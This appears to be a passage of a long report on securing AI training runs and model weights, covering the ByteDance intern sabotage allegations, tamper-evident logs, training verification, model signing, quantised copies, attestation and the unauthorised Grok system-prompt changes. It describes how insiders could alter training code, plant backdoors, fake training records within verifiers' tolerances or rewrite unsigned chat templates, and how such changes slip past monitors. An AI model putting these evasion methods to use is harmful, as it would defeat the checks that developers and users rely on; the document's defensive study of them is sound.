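Tian gave his account on a podcast in October 2026, days after reports that his new AI company had raised nearly $30 million. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), summarises the interview. Tian said that another intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their programs, and that complaints to the team's leader had achieved nothing. He responded by stopping that intern's programs.

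Several former colleagues then circulated a written reply, which they say rests on internal records and code. Some signed it with their real names, and Phoenix found that two of them were joint first authors on Goku, one of the affected projects. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a column in the Chinese business press, compares their reply with what Tian and ByteDance have said:

| | Tian | ByteDance | Former colleagues |
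|---|---|---|---|
| When | About 10 days | June and July 2024 | March to July 2024 |
| What he did | Stalled or stopped programs about five times | Wrote and altered code | Altered shared software and a component model, and stopped programs |
| Whose work | One intern's | A team's research project | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |
| Why | To stop the intern from taking others' resources | Unhappy with how the team shared its resources | His own project was short of computing power |

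According to the former colleagues, the trouble began with LlamaGen, an image project that interns ran on fewer than 100 processors. It relied on a published language model to interpret users' prompts, and somebody had altered the project's copy. The problem disappeared when LlamaGen's author downloaded a fresh copy, but nobody worked out the cause.

Training on Goku, the video project, at first broke down every day or two, and later could hardly run for two or three hours. For a month or two, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. The former colleagues say that Tian attended meetings about the faults and changed his code based on what the team planned to check next.

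On July 30 a team member looking into a fault came across altered code in the training software on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. Tian said he had wanted to study the code, and the team took the matter no further that day. The next day a colleague found many programs in Tian's personal folder that looked designed to disrupt training, and ByteDance's security staff questioned him.

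Tian denies touching anyone else's experiments. He says he explained everything at a large internal meeting in late July and apologised to those present.

### The lawsuit

A Beijing court accepted ByteDance's case in November 2024. Besides the 8 million yuan, the company asked for 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode (2024). Company insiders quoted in 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) said ByteDance sued because Tian kept denying responsibility and blamed other interns. Tian says he never blamed anyone else.

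The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's larger claim and its demand for an apology. According to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), Bloomberg saw a ruling under which he also forfeited all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his wages for three years plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so it may already include the forfeited wages. ByteDance appealed. As of mid-October 2026, the appeal was still pending and the first judgment had not been published.

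### A login that still worked

Another Beijing case shows what can happen when a company withdraws someone's permission to use a system without revoking their password. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that an AI company moved one department's files to a new cluster and told the staff they were no longer allowed to use the old one. Everyone in the department acknowledged the message.

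In September 2024 an engineer from that department, identified only as Wang, logged in to the old cluster with his old account. He couldn't find his own department's folder, so he opened another department's folder, entered a command to delete everything in it, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced it to his computer and stopped it. The command affected about 89 terabytes, including models the company had developed and their training data. Wang got five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court upheld the sentence in June 2026.

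Disabling the old accounts would have prevented this. Individual accounts helped at Goku, where the login records quickly narrowed the suspects to two. But they showed only who had been on the machine. A record of which account changed which file would have been harder to explain away.

Two-person approval is meant to stop a bad change before it takes effect. Nobody can add code to the shared training program until a second engineer has read and accepted it. This might not have protected Goku, because someone allegedly changed software already installed on the machines. The developer would also have to rebuild each machine from an approved copy before a run and prevent engineers from editing the installed files. A reviewer can also miss a subtle change, and two dishonest engineers can approve each other's work.

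Researchers who change their code many times a day will find constant approvals hard to work with. *SciCheck* suggests a compromise for a related problem, in which researchers experiment freely without recording anything, then commit to the data, model design, settings and procedure in a "blueprint" before any run they want someone else to verify. A developer could require a second signature only when researchers commit to the blueprint.

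### What to record about a run

To reconstruct a training run, an investigator needs the data, code, settings and random seeds. A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, such as the order in which the model sees its data, so reusing the seed reproduces those choices. Tan and colleagues would also record the versions of the supporting software, the type of processor, the start and end times, and hashes of the training log and the finished files.

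If the former colleagues are right about LlamaGen, someone could have exposed the altered component in minutes by comparing the hash of the project's copy with the hash of the publisher's. File dates are much weaker evidence. The former colleagues say a script replaced parts of the training software and then restored the files' original dates and owners, but it couldn't have preserved their hashes.

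If the developer hashes the software only when it sets up a machine, the record won't show whether somebody changed a file a week later. A separate program has to hash the installed files again when the run starts and at intervals during it, and the people doing the training must not be able to alter that program.

The developer should hash the checkpoints too, though this won't reveal interference that happened before it saved them.

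### A Merkle tree with four entries

A long run produces a huge number of hashes, and an insider who can edit the list can replace any of them. A Merkle tree combines the whole list into a single hash, called the root.

Suppose a log has four entries: the list of data files, the training code, the settings with the seed, and the first checkpoint. The software hashes each entry. It joins the first two hashes and hashes the combined text, then does the same with the last two. It then joins the two new hashes and hashes them to get the root. The hashes in the table are invented and two characters long, but real ones usually have 64.

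| What the software hashes | Original | After somebody changes the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1, data list | 4a | 4a |
| Entry 2, code | 91 | 91 |
| Entry 3, settings and seed | c7 | 2e |
| Entry 4, checkpoint | 58 | 58 |
| Entries 1 and 2 together | b3 | b3 |
| Entries 3 and 4 together | 6d | f0 |
| Root | e2 | 17 |

The new seed changes the hash of entry 3, the combined hash of entries 3 and 4, and the root. An investigator who has all the original hashes can follow the differences down from the root to the altered entry. An auditor who knows the original root can check entry 3 using only that entry, the hash of entry 4, and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. In a log of a million entries, checking one entry takes about 20 other hashes.

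Deleting entry 3 would change the root as well, because entry 4 would no longer have the same partner. If the auditor also knows there should be four entries, a log with three is obviously incomplete.

In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. Suppose the run produces four more entries. The software builds a second tree from them and hashes the two roots together, so the old root, e2, becomes the root of the new tree's left half. An auditor who kept e2 needs only the root of the right half to confirm that the first four entries are still there and unchanged.

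A Merkle tree can't reveal an event that nobody logged. The logging software should therefore write entries automatically, including one every minute or so when nothing has happened, so that switching it off leaves a gap in the log.

### Who should hold the root

An insider who can rewrite the log can also compute a new root to match, so the check works only if the original root has already been stored somewhere the insider doesn't control. This could be with a security team that has no role in training, with an outside auditor or on a public ledger. A copy held outside the company is better if managers might order the falsification, as they did at Able.

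The root hash is easy to store, and a developer can give it to someone else without disclosing its data or weights. The holder can use it to show that somebody changed the log, but not to recover the original entries, so the developer also needs a separate copy of them.

An insider can still alter the latest entries until the next root is sent. *SciCheck* calls for a new root after each epoch (one pass through the training data). That is reasonable for its small models, whose runs take seconds. A large language model may pass through most of its data only once, over weeks or months, so its developer would have to send roots far more often than once per epoch.

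### Repeating part of a run

A verifier can repeat some of the training and compare the result with the record to check whether the record was true when it was made.

In 2021 researchers proposed a method of this kind called proof-of-learning. The developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the same data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. According to *SciCheck*, later researchers showed that forging records that pass this check can take less work than honest training. One likely reason is that the verifier has to tolerate small differences, so forged checkpoints only have to be close enough.

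*SciCheck* builds on proof-of-learning by dividing a run into segments of 50 training steps. For each segment, the developer saves the starting checkpoint, the order of the data and the final weights, and puts their hashes in a Merkle tree. After the developer hands over the tree's root, the verifier picks ten segments at random, reruns them and measures how far the results are from the recorded ones.

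The researchers tried this on three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. In some runs they reversed the direction of a share of the weight updates at every step. In others they corrupted part of the training data, or stopped training early and faked the rest of the record.

| Interference | Amount | Dishonest runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed weight updates | 10% to 50% of updates | None |
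| Corrupted data | 10% to 50% of examples | None |
| Faked record | Last 10% of the run | 31% to 47% |
| Faked record | Last 30% of the run | 2% to 4% |
| Faked record | Last half of the run | None |

The verifier wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs of one network, which told cats from dogs, and none of the others.

The faked runs passed about as often as simple arithmetic predicts. If 10% of the segments are fake, ten random picks will all miss them about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Picking 29 segments would reduce this to about 5%. The developer must hand over the roots for the whole run before it learns which segments were picked. Otherwise, once the verifier has used all ten picks, the developer can safely fake the rest.

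Random checks are much less effective against a brief change. If somebody tampers with a single segment to plant a backdoor, repeating ten randomly chosen segments would find it only 1.5% to 12% of the time, depending on how many segments the run has. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the verifier would have to repeat 95% of the run. The verifier should also check that each segment starts with the weights that the previous one ended with, and that the last segment ends with the model the developer delivered. Otherwise the developer could present genuine segments from one run and deliver a model from another.

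The test caught corrupted data only because the verifier repeated the training on the clean data named in the blueprint. If the approved dataset is already poisoned, the verifier will train on the same poisoned text and get the same result.

A company looking for an insider is in a better position than a customer checking a developer it doesn't trust, because it can save the checkpoints itself. It could repeat a suspicious stretch of training on a machine built from the approved software. If the fault disappears, something on the original machine is probably different. The Goku team tried to reproduce faults on other machines, but the faults were intermittent. A machine set up with the same tampered installation script would also have had the problem.

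### Storage, rounding and cost

Even an honest repeat of a training run may not give exactly the same weights. Processors handle thousands of sums in parallel, and the order in which they add up the results affects the rounding. The researchers therefore had their verifier repeat segments of its own run to see how much variation to allow.

For the cat-and-dog network, the allowance varied from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved during the segment. One faked run passed even though the verifier had picked the segment in which training stopped, because 35 of the segment's 50 steps were genuine and the error of 58% was within that verifier's allowance of 65%. An allowance this large gives an attacker a lot of room for small changes.

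Keeping every checkpoint took up to 3.8 gigabytes for a model with 500,000 parameters. At the same rate, a model with 13 billion parameters would need about 100 terabytes, and one with a trillion would need 7,600 terabytes. In *SciCheck*, the developer can delete most checkpoints after each epoch and keep only the segments that the verifier picked, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But nobody can examine the deleted checkpoints if a suspicion arises later.

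The whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the model. Most of this was for a full training run that the verifier did as a baseline. Repeating the ten segments took less than a second and a half. For a large model, a developer would probably have enough computing for the spot-check but not for the baseline run.

### Signed claims and cryptographic proofs

Tan and colleagues want developers to sign claims about a training run using existing software-signing tools. Each signature would cover both the claim and the hash of the resulting file, so nobody could attach the claim to a different model. They have not tested the idea on any model, but they propose to measure how long the checks take and how often harmless files fail them.

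If software on the training cluster signs claims automatically, an insider with administrator rights may be able to make it sign false ones. The signing key is safer on a separate system that compares each claim with the log before signing it.

Signed records might have settled another of the former colleagues' allegations, that the image model Tian's project offered them for daily testing was really PixArt, a freely available model developed elsewhere. Testers noticed only that city buildings kept appearing in the backgrounds, which the former colleagues blame on a word secretly added to every prompt. Tian and ByteDance had not responded to this allegation when Phoenix published its article on the two accounts. If the test server had reported the hash of its weights, anyone could have compared it with the hashes of the project's checkpoints.

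A zero-knowledge proof offers stronger evidence. It lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers. The developer publishes hashes of the original weights, the data and the final weights. It writes the training as a very long list of equations and computes a proof that the hidden numbers satisfy all of them and match the hashes. The verifier can check the proof without repeating the training.

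Generating the proof takes far more computation than the training itself, because every multiplication adds to the list of equations. Proofs are therefore more realistic for fine-tuning than for pre-training, since fine-tuning involves fewer steps and some methods change only a small set of added weights. A valid proof would rule out the kind of hidden change to the training software that the former colleagues allege, but it would not rule out poisoned data.

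### Who reads the logs

Able's audit trail recorded the fraud for years, but nobody read it. The Goku team read its logs day and night and still found the altered code by accident. The logs showed that training kept failing, but large runs can fail for so many reasons that the team couldn't tell sabotage from faulty hardware.

Software can do part of this work without judgment, such as comparing the hash of every installed file with an approved list and sending an alert when one differs. Other signs need interpretation, and the evidence that software can interpret them is mixed.

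*SciCheck* also tests whether a program can spot interference from 15 or 16 statistics recorded at each training step. One measures how far the updates to the weights agree in direction. Reversing 10% of the updates lowers this agreement to about 64% of its normal value, and reversing 30% lowers it to about 16%. The program raised an alarm when the agreement fell below 40% of the verifier's own value. It caught every run with 30% or more of the updates reversed, but with 10% reversed, it caught no runs on two of the networks and 29% of runs on the third.

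A more general anomaly detector was good at ranking corrupted data as more suspicious than honest data on two of the networks, but at its original settings it rejected almost no runs of any kind. When the researchers tuned the combined program to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs, it rejected between 5% and 10% of them with a new verifier, which is enough false alarms that a team training hundreds of models would soon start ignoring them.

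These disturbances were also large. The weakest data attack corrupted a tenth of the examples, a far larger share than Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. Poisoning as slight as theirs is unlikely to change these statistics noticeably.

A developer could have a language model read the logs as well. Before relying on it or any other automatic reviewer, the developer should have someone outside the training team plant harmless changes in a few small runs and count how many the reviewer reports. The reports should also go to someone outside the team because, according to the former colleagues, Tian was in the group chat where the Goku team discussed each new fault.

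## Weights after release: signing, hosting and the Grok prompt changes

Records made during training cover a model only up to its release. After that, the files pass through companies and volunteers whom the developer may not know, and any of them can change what the user runs.

### From the developer's repository to the user

Hugging Face, the largest public hub for downloadable weights, had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. People who want to run a model on an ordinary computer typically download a smaller, quantised copy that a third party made and posted under a separate account, rather than the developer's own file. Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and small groups who compress and repost models now determine much of what typical users can run. A business may have a cloud provider fetch the weights and run them. People who use a model through a website or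 an app never see the files.

Documentation of models after release is sparse. *modelDNA* (2026) points out that Hugging Face has an optional field for naming the model that another was built from, but nobody verifies the answer. It cites an earlier survey in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent.

It is also hard to warn people who use a vulnerable model, because its developer usually has no list of who received it, whereas a drug maker can look up which customers received a bad lot. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable and found references to them in 5,040 code repositories. Developers had built 419 other models on 136 of the flagged ones. Most of the flagged models seem to get little use, since only 3.9% appeared in any of the web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

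### An altered model under a misspelt name

In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security showed how easily someone could impersonate a developer. It edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the misspelled name "EleuterAI". The altered model's accuracy on a benchmark of toxic language was within 0.1% of the original's, so that test would not have revealed the edit.

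Reflection-70B, released in September 2024, involved a different kind of misrepresentation. Its promoters presented it as a breakthrough version of an existing model, but according to *modelDNA*, outsiders discredited the claims by comparing its weights with those of other models.

Comparing weights is a bit like a drug maker's identity test, because it examines the material and ignores the label. *modelDNA* describes a program that reads only a sample of the weights, taken at fixed positions so that samples from different models can be compared directly. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes, or roughly 1% to 2% of a full-precision file. The comparison can show which family a model belongs to, but not whether changes to it are harmless.

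### How a developer signs a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for model signatures in June 2025. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, writes the hashes into a list and signs the list. The signature sits in a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to alter or repackage the model.

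Sigstore, a free signing service, lets developers sign models without having to guard a secret key for years. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person or automated job doing the signing first logs in, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that login. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.

Sigstore then records the signature and the certificate in a public log. The log is meant to stop a rogue insider from quietly releasing a model in the company's name, because the company can see every signature made under its identity, but this works only if someone at the company monitors the log.

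To verify the model, the user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the list and checks the signature on the list. It also checks that the signer is the one the user expected. Without the check on the signer, signing would not have exposed Mithril's upload, because Mithril could have put a valid signature on its own files.

The signer decides which files go on the list. In this example, which uses invented hashes, the signer has left out the chat template, a small file that arranges a user's messages into the text the model reads.

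| File | Hash on the signed list | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c | 7c |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | 19 | 19 |
| Settings | e4 | e4 |
| Chat template | Not listed | 5b |

All three listed files match and the signature is valid, but somebody could have rewritten the template to add instructions to every conversation.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested what such files can do on fifteen models. They changed only the surrounding script and its settings file, not the models, so that the two files together altered the model's answers, for example by inserting a notice. In five recent models, the change still took effect 75% to 82% of the time when the signature covered the weights but not these files. A signature over the whole bundle blocked it completely. The attacker in their scenario reposts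 somebody else's model, so the user also has to accept only the original developer's signature.

### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) that it signs all its Command models on Hugging Face. OpenSSF describes a prototype that builds signing into Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google.

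Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the most widely used models were signed in 2026. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) covered Hugging Face and three ordinary software registries. It found that signatures became more common when a registry made them mandatory, and that better signing tools improved the quality of signatures. If models follow the same pattern, signing will probably stay patchy while it is voluntary.

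The signed models in NVIDIA's illustration include Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA made the signature, so it shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published. To check whether they match what Meta released, a user needs a signature or a hash from Meta.

Checking signatures appears to be even rarer than signing. Under NVIDIA's instructions, the user installs a tool, downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's public certificate and runs a command. The certificate comes from the same online service as the model, so an intruder who controlled that service might be able to replace both. A user who had saved the certificate before the intrusion would be safer.

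People increasingly leave installation to AI coding assistants. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested six models on installing research software and found that none ever ran a verification command. The most expensive, Fable, didn't open any available trust information in 50 trials. The test used software packages, but there is little reason to expect assistants to check weights more carefully. The study recommends building the check into the program that runs the assistant, so that it runs on every installation.

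A repository could also do the checking for everyone, and Sigstore suggests that the repository could sign any unsigned model as it arrives. That signature would protect users against later tampering, but not against a bad upload. In *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, Nesbitt (2026) notes that when a software registry signs what it receives, a release uploaded with a stolen login is signed just like a genuine one.

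### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a particular signer approved the listed files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the model was clean when the developer signed it. Google (2025) recommends signing during training and verifying before every use, and says that users can then trust the model as long as nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. The ByteDance case shows that this condition can't be taken for granted.

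In December 2024, attackers broke into the release process of Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software. The first malicious releases came out of the project's own automated system, so they carried genuine attestations showing where they had been built. The attackers uploaded a later batch without attestations, using a leaked access token. Nesbitt explains that this difference let investigators separate the two batches. The attestations hadn't stopped anyone from installing the malicious versions, but they were useful evidence afterwards, like the audit trail at Able.

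The signing system can itself be faulty. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on December 3, 2026, describes a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker with one stolen login token forge valid signatures indefinitely, although the certificate should have expired after about ten minutes. Sigstore's maintainers fixed it on November 22, the day Chainguard reported it. Anyone still using older verification software presumably needs to update it.

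OpenSSF's format could eventually carry more information. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group working with OpenSSF, proposes that companies start with plain signatures, then link each model's signature to those of the models it came from, and finally add signed statements that software can check against a policy (OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025)). C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a rival scheme, adapted from one for photographs and video. Its record for a fine-tuned model lists the base model and the fine-tuning data as ingredients, each with a hash. Such a record resembles a drug maker's record of which lots went into a batch and would make recalls easier.

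### Compressed copies that nobody can check

The developer's signature doesn't cover a quantised copy. The person who made the copy can sign it, but they could also sign a tampered one. To confirm that the copy is faithful to the original, somebody else has to repeat the quantisation and get exactly the same file.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a popular format for quantised models. None of the 198 that contained GGUF weights recorded everything the paper's checking procedure required. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148, but none recorded the build environment, meaning the processor, compiler and arithmetic settings used to make the quantised copy.

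The environment matters because it affects rounding. A quantising program splits the weights into small blocks, searches for the scale that gives the smallest error in each block, and stores each weight as a small whole number to be multiplied by that scale. Some builds of the program calculate a product and a sum in one step and round once, while others round the product first. With two significant digits, 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6 comes to 0.09 if the computer rounds once, but 0.10 if it rounds 1.69 to 1.7 before subtracting. Much smaller differences can change which of two nearly equal scales the program picks, and so change the stored numbers.

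Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. Using only the information on the model's page, they rebuilt one. When they also supplied the arithmetic setting and the exact precision used for each part of the model, they rebuilt seven on an Intel-type processor and five on an ARM processor. So most of the copies were genuine, but a user had no practical way to verify this.

The publisher had also run the model on sample text, the calibration data, to measure which weights matter most. When Liu and Tsai repeated this with the same text, they got slightly different measurements, and 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights did not match the publisher's. The publisher therefore has to release the measurements themselves, with a hash.

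Without an exact match, a verifier has to tolerate innocent differences, such as those between repeated training runs, and an attacker can make changes that fall within that tolerance. In Liu and Tsai's tests, scattered changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights, or about 3 million in their 1.5-billion-parameter model, could pass as rounding differences. Their statistical check also missed a targeted edit to one part of the model.

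This problem looks fixable. With the latest software, one compiler setting made the files identical on both types of processor for every format tested, with no measurable loss of quality. Publishers would have to adopt the setting and record a few more details. Even then, an exact match would show only that the copy is faithful, not whether someone had designed the original to misbehave once quantised.

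### Between storage and the serving system

A company that runs a model for many users needs to start extra copies when demand rises. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used open-source system that does this. Each new copy usually downloads the weights from cloud storage again, and KServe identifies them by an address, not a hash. As with the lapsed web domains in image datasets, the file at an address can change. An intruder who gets into the storage account can swap the weights, and the next copy to start will load the replacement without warning.

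Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's downloader check a model's files against an expected hash or signature, and refuse to start the model if they don't match. Speed matters because the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass after the download added up to 53%. In July 2026 the proposal was still under review, and companies that wanted such a check had to set it up themselves.

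This check happens only when a copy starts. A malicious program with access to the same files could alter them a minute later.

### Remote attestation

Someone who uses a model over the internet can't hash its files. Remote attestation is meant to give them evidence from the hardware instead. The chip maker puts a secret key in the processor. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs a report containing the hashes. The user's device checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. The device also sends a new random number for the report to include, so the host can't reuse a report from before it changed the software.

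Apple has run a system like this, called Private Cloud Compute, since 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple puts the hashes of its server software in a public append-only log, and the phone encrypts each request so that only servers running a logged version can read it. Researchers can download and inspect the software. Apple could still log a bad version, but it couldn't run one secretly without defeating the attestation.

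An attestation covers only what the hardware measured. If the machine loads its weights or system prompt after the measurement, the report identifies the program that loaded them but not their contents. The program then has to hash them itself and add the hashes to the report.

The host also has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract the keys that sign these reports. A host with those keys could forge the reports. Remote attestation therefore protects better against a hacker or a rogue administrator working remotely than against a dishonest host.

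Developers, by contrast, worry that a host will run their weights on machines they didn't approve. The company OPAQUE has proposed a standard that would tie weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### Testing a hosted model from outside

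If the weights are public, a customer can test a host without its cooperation by running a trusted copy of the model, sending the same prompts to both, and comparing the answers. Models choose their words partly at random, so the two sets of answers will differ even if the host is running the same model. In that case, though, the host's answers should resemble the trusted copy's about as closely as the trusted copy's resemble one another. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, the customer can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and measure the gap between them each time.

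Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*, a 2025 conference paper, and set its false alarm rate at 5%. With about ten answers per prompt, it typically detected 77% of the altered models they tried, including quantised and fine-tuned ones. They tested commercial hosts of four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 of 31 services gave answers that didn't match Meta's weights. If all 31 had served those weights unaltered, the test would have flagged one or two by chance.

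The 11 hosts weren't necessarily cheating, because the test can't distinguish tampering from a software bug or from quantising a model to save money. A single result can also be wrong. If 10 of 100 hosts serve altered models, a test with these error rates will catch about eight of them and wrongly flag four or five of the other 90, so a customer should repeat the test before complaining.

A host that knows about the test can make model substitution harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based on text alone work poorly when the host uses a quantised version of the model or sends only some requests to a cheaper one.

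Tests can be much more sensitive if the host cooperates. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues had the verifier use the same random seed as the host, which removes most of the chance variation. Their method distinguished a model quantised to four bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens of output.

None of these tests is likely to find a well-made backdoor, because the customer doesn't know the trigger.

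### The changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it also replies to posts on the social network X. In February and May 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt, or standing instructions, without authorisation.

Users discovered the first change when they asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X. The reasoning it displayed mentioned an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out. He noted that the company deliberately let people see Grok's system prompt, which is why they could find the change so quickly.

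The second change was more obvious. On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The next day, xAI said that somebody had modified the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic, and that the change violated its internal policies. Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes. In its statement, xAI didn't identify the person or explain how they bypassed the review.

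According to xAI, the prompt change did not involve the weights. A signature on the weights would therefore have remained valid, as would an attestation covering only the weights and the serving software. An attestation that included a hash of the prompt could have exposed the change, provided the person who changed the prompt couldn't also approve the new hash.

Statistical tests might have caught the May change, because it affected answers on many subjects. They would probably have missed the February one unless the tester asked about misinformation. xAI hadn't released Grok 3's weights, so an outsider would have had to compare the model's answers with its earlier ones, and that test would also have flagged a legitimate update.

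xAI promised additional checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review. In FDA's terms, this would mean blocking unauthorised changes by technical means instead of relying on staff to follow a procedure. It also promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Publishing the prompts lets outsiders see and criticise the changes that xAI chooses to post. But it doesn't show that Grok is using the published prompt, just as a printout at Able didn't show what was in the electronic file. If the hardware reported a hash of the running prompt, outsiders could compare it with a hash of the published one.

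In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI again said the underlying model was not the cause. It blamed an update to code that ran before the model, saying the update had brought back outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, so if the monitoring team promised in May was already working, it didn't stop the problem quickly.

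## Two rulebooks for AI data: EU Annex 22 and the 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners

xAI wrote its own rules for changing Grok's instructions, and no outside inspector checked whether staff followed them. Two official documents from 2025 give an idea of what outside rules could look like. European drug regulators drafted requirements for AI models used in drug plants, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies published advice on protecting the data that models learn from. The drug regulators have inspectors but gave little thought to attackers. The security agencies gave attackers a lot of thought, but they can't send anyone to check whether developers take their advice.

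### Which models Annex 22 covers

The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice does roughly the same job as the US CGMP rules. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of national inspectorates, asked for comments on three drafts. Two revise existing parts of the guide, Chapter 4 on documentation and Annex 11 on computerised systems. The third, *Annex 22*, is new and deals with AI.

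The trade article *EMA* (2025) reports that Chapter 4 would grow from 9 pages to 17 and adopt "ALCOA++", which adds tests to ALCOA, such as whether a record is complete and traceable. According to GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide*, the new Annex 11 would be stricter about suppliers, audit trails, electronic signatures and security.

Annex 22 applies to models that learned from data and do work in which a mistake could directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity. One example would be a model that checks photographs of filled vials and rejects the cracked ones. The model must be static, meaning it doesn't keep learning while the plant uses it, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Large language models usually pick their words partly at random, and under the draft, plants shouldn't use them for critical work. For non-critical work, a qualified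 person must ensure the output is fit for purpose.

### Keeping test data away from the developers

A model can score well on examples it was trained on and still fail on new ones. The draft therefore requires plants to keep test data separate from training data, either by collecting it after training or by setting it aside beforehand. If a plant sets data aside, anyone who has ever had access to it may not develop or train the model. The plant has to restrict access, keep an audit trail of who opened or changed the test data, and make sure no copies exist elsewhere. If a firm is too small to keep these groups of staff separate, someone who may have seen the test data can work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

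The plant also has to record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times. The number of times matters because repeated testing can turn a failure into a pass. Suppose a model must classify at least 95% of 400 vials correctly to pass. A model with a true accuracy of 94% has a little under a one-in-four chance of passing. If the developer tries five such models, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is almost three in four.

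This is the AI equivalent of retesting tablets until a sample passes, and PIC/S treats it similarly. The plant must document, investigate and justify any failure to meet the criteria and any decision to leave out test data.

The draft gives training data much less protection. It doesn't restrict who may change the data or call for an audit trail of changes. Suppose somebody adds photographs to the training set that show cracked vials with a small blue dot on the label, and marks the vials as acceptable. The model may learn to accept any cracked vial with a blue dot. If the test set contains no blue dots, the model can still pass, however carefully the plant guarded the test data.

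The draft also calls for recording which features of each test image led to the model's decision and having someone review them. This could expose a model that classifies vials by the lighting in the room, but not the reaction to blue dots, because the reviewer sees only what the model did with the test images.

### Detecting changes after approval

A plant must put a model under change control before using it. It must then document any change to the model, the system around it or the manufacturing process, and decide whether to retest the model. It must fully justify any decision not to retest.

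The plant also needs "effective measures" to detect unauthorised changes. PIC/S doesn't specify any, but the simplest would probably be to compare the model's hash with that of the approved version each time the model loads.

Finally, the plant has to monitor the model's performance and check that the inputs still resemble those it was meant for. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by a consultant, shows why. One of his clients had built a tool to rate the severity of plant incidents. It was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the client also used it at a packaging site. When words from the training data, such as "sterile", were missing, the tool rated incidents low or medium, including some that should have been high.

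Quality staff had approved every rating, because each one looked reasonable. The fault became visible only when somebody compared a few months of ratings by site. Nobody had tampered with this tool, but a poisoned model's answers could get past reviewers in the same way.

### What industry asked for

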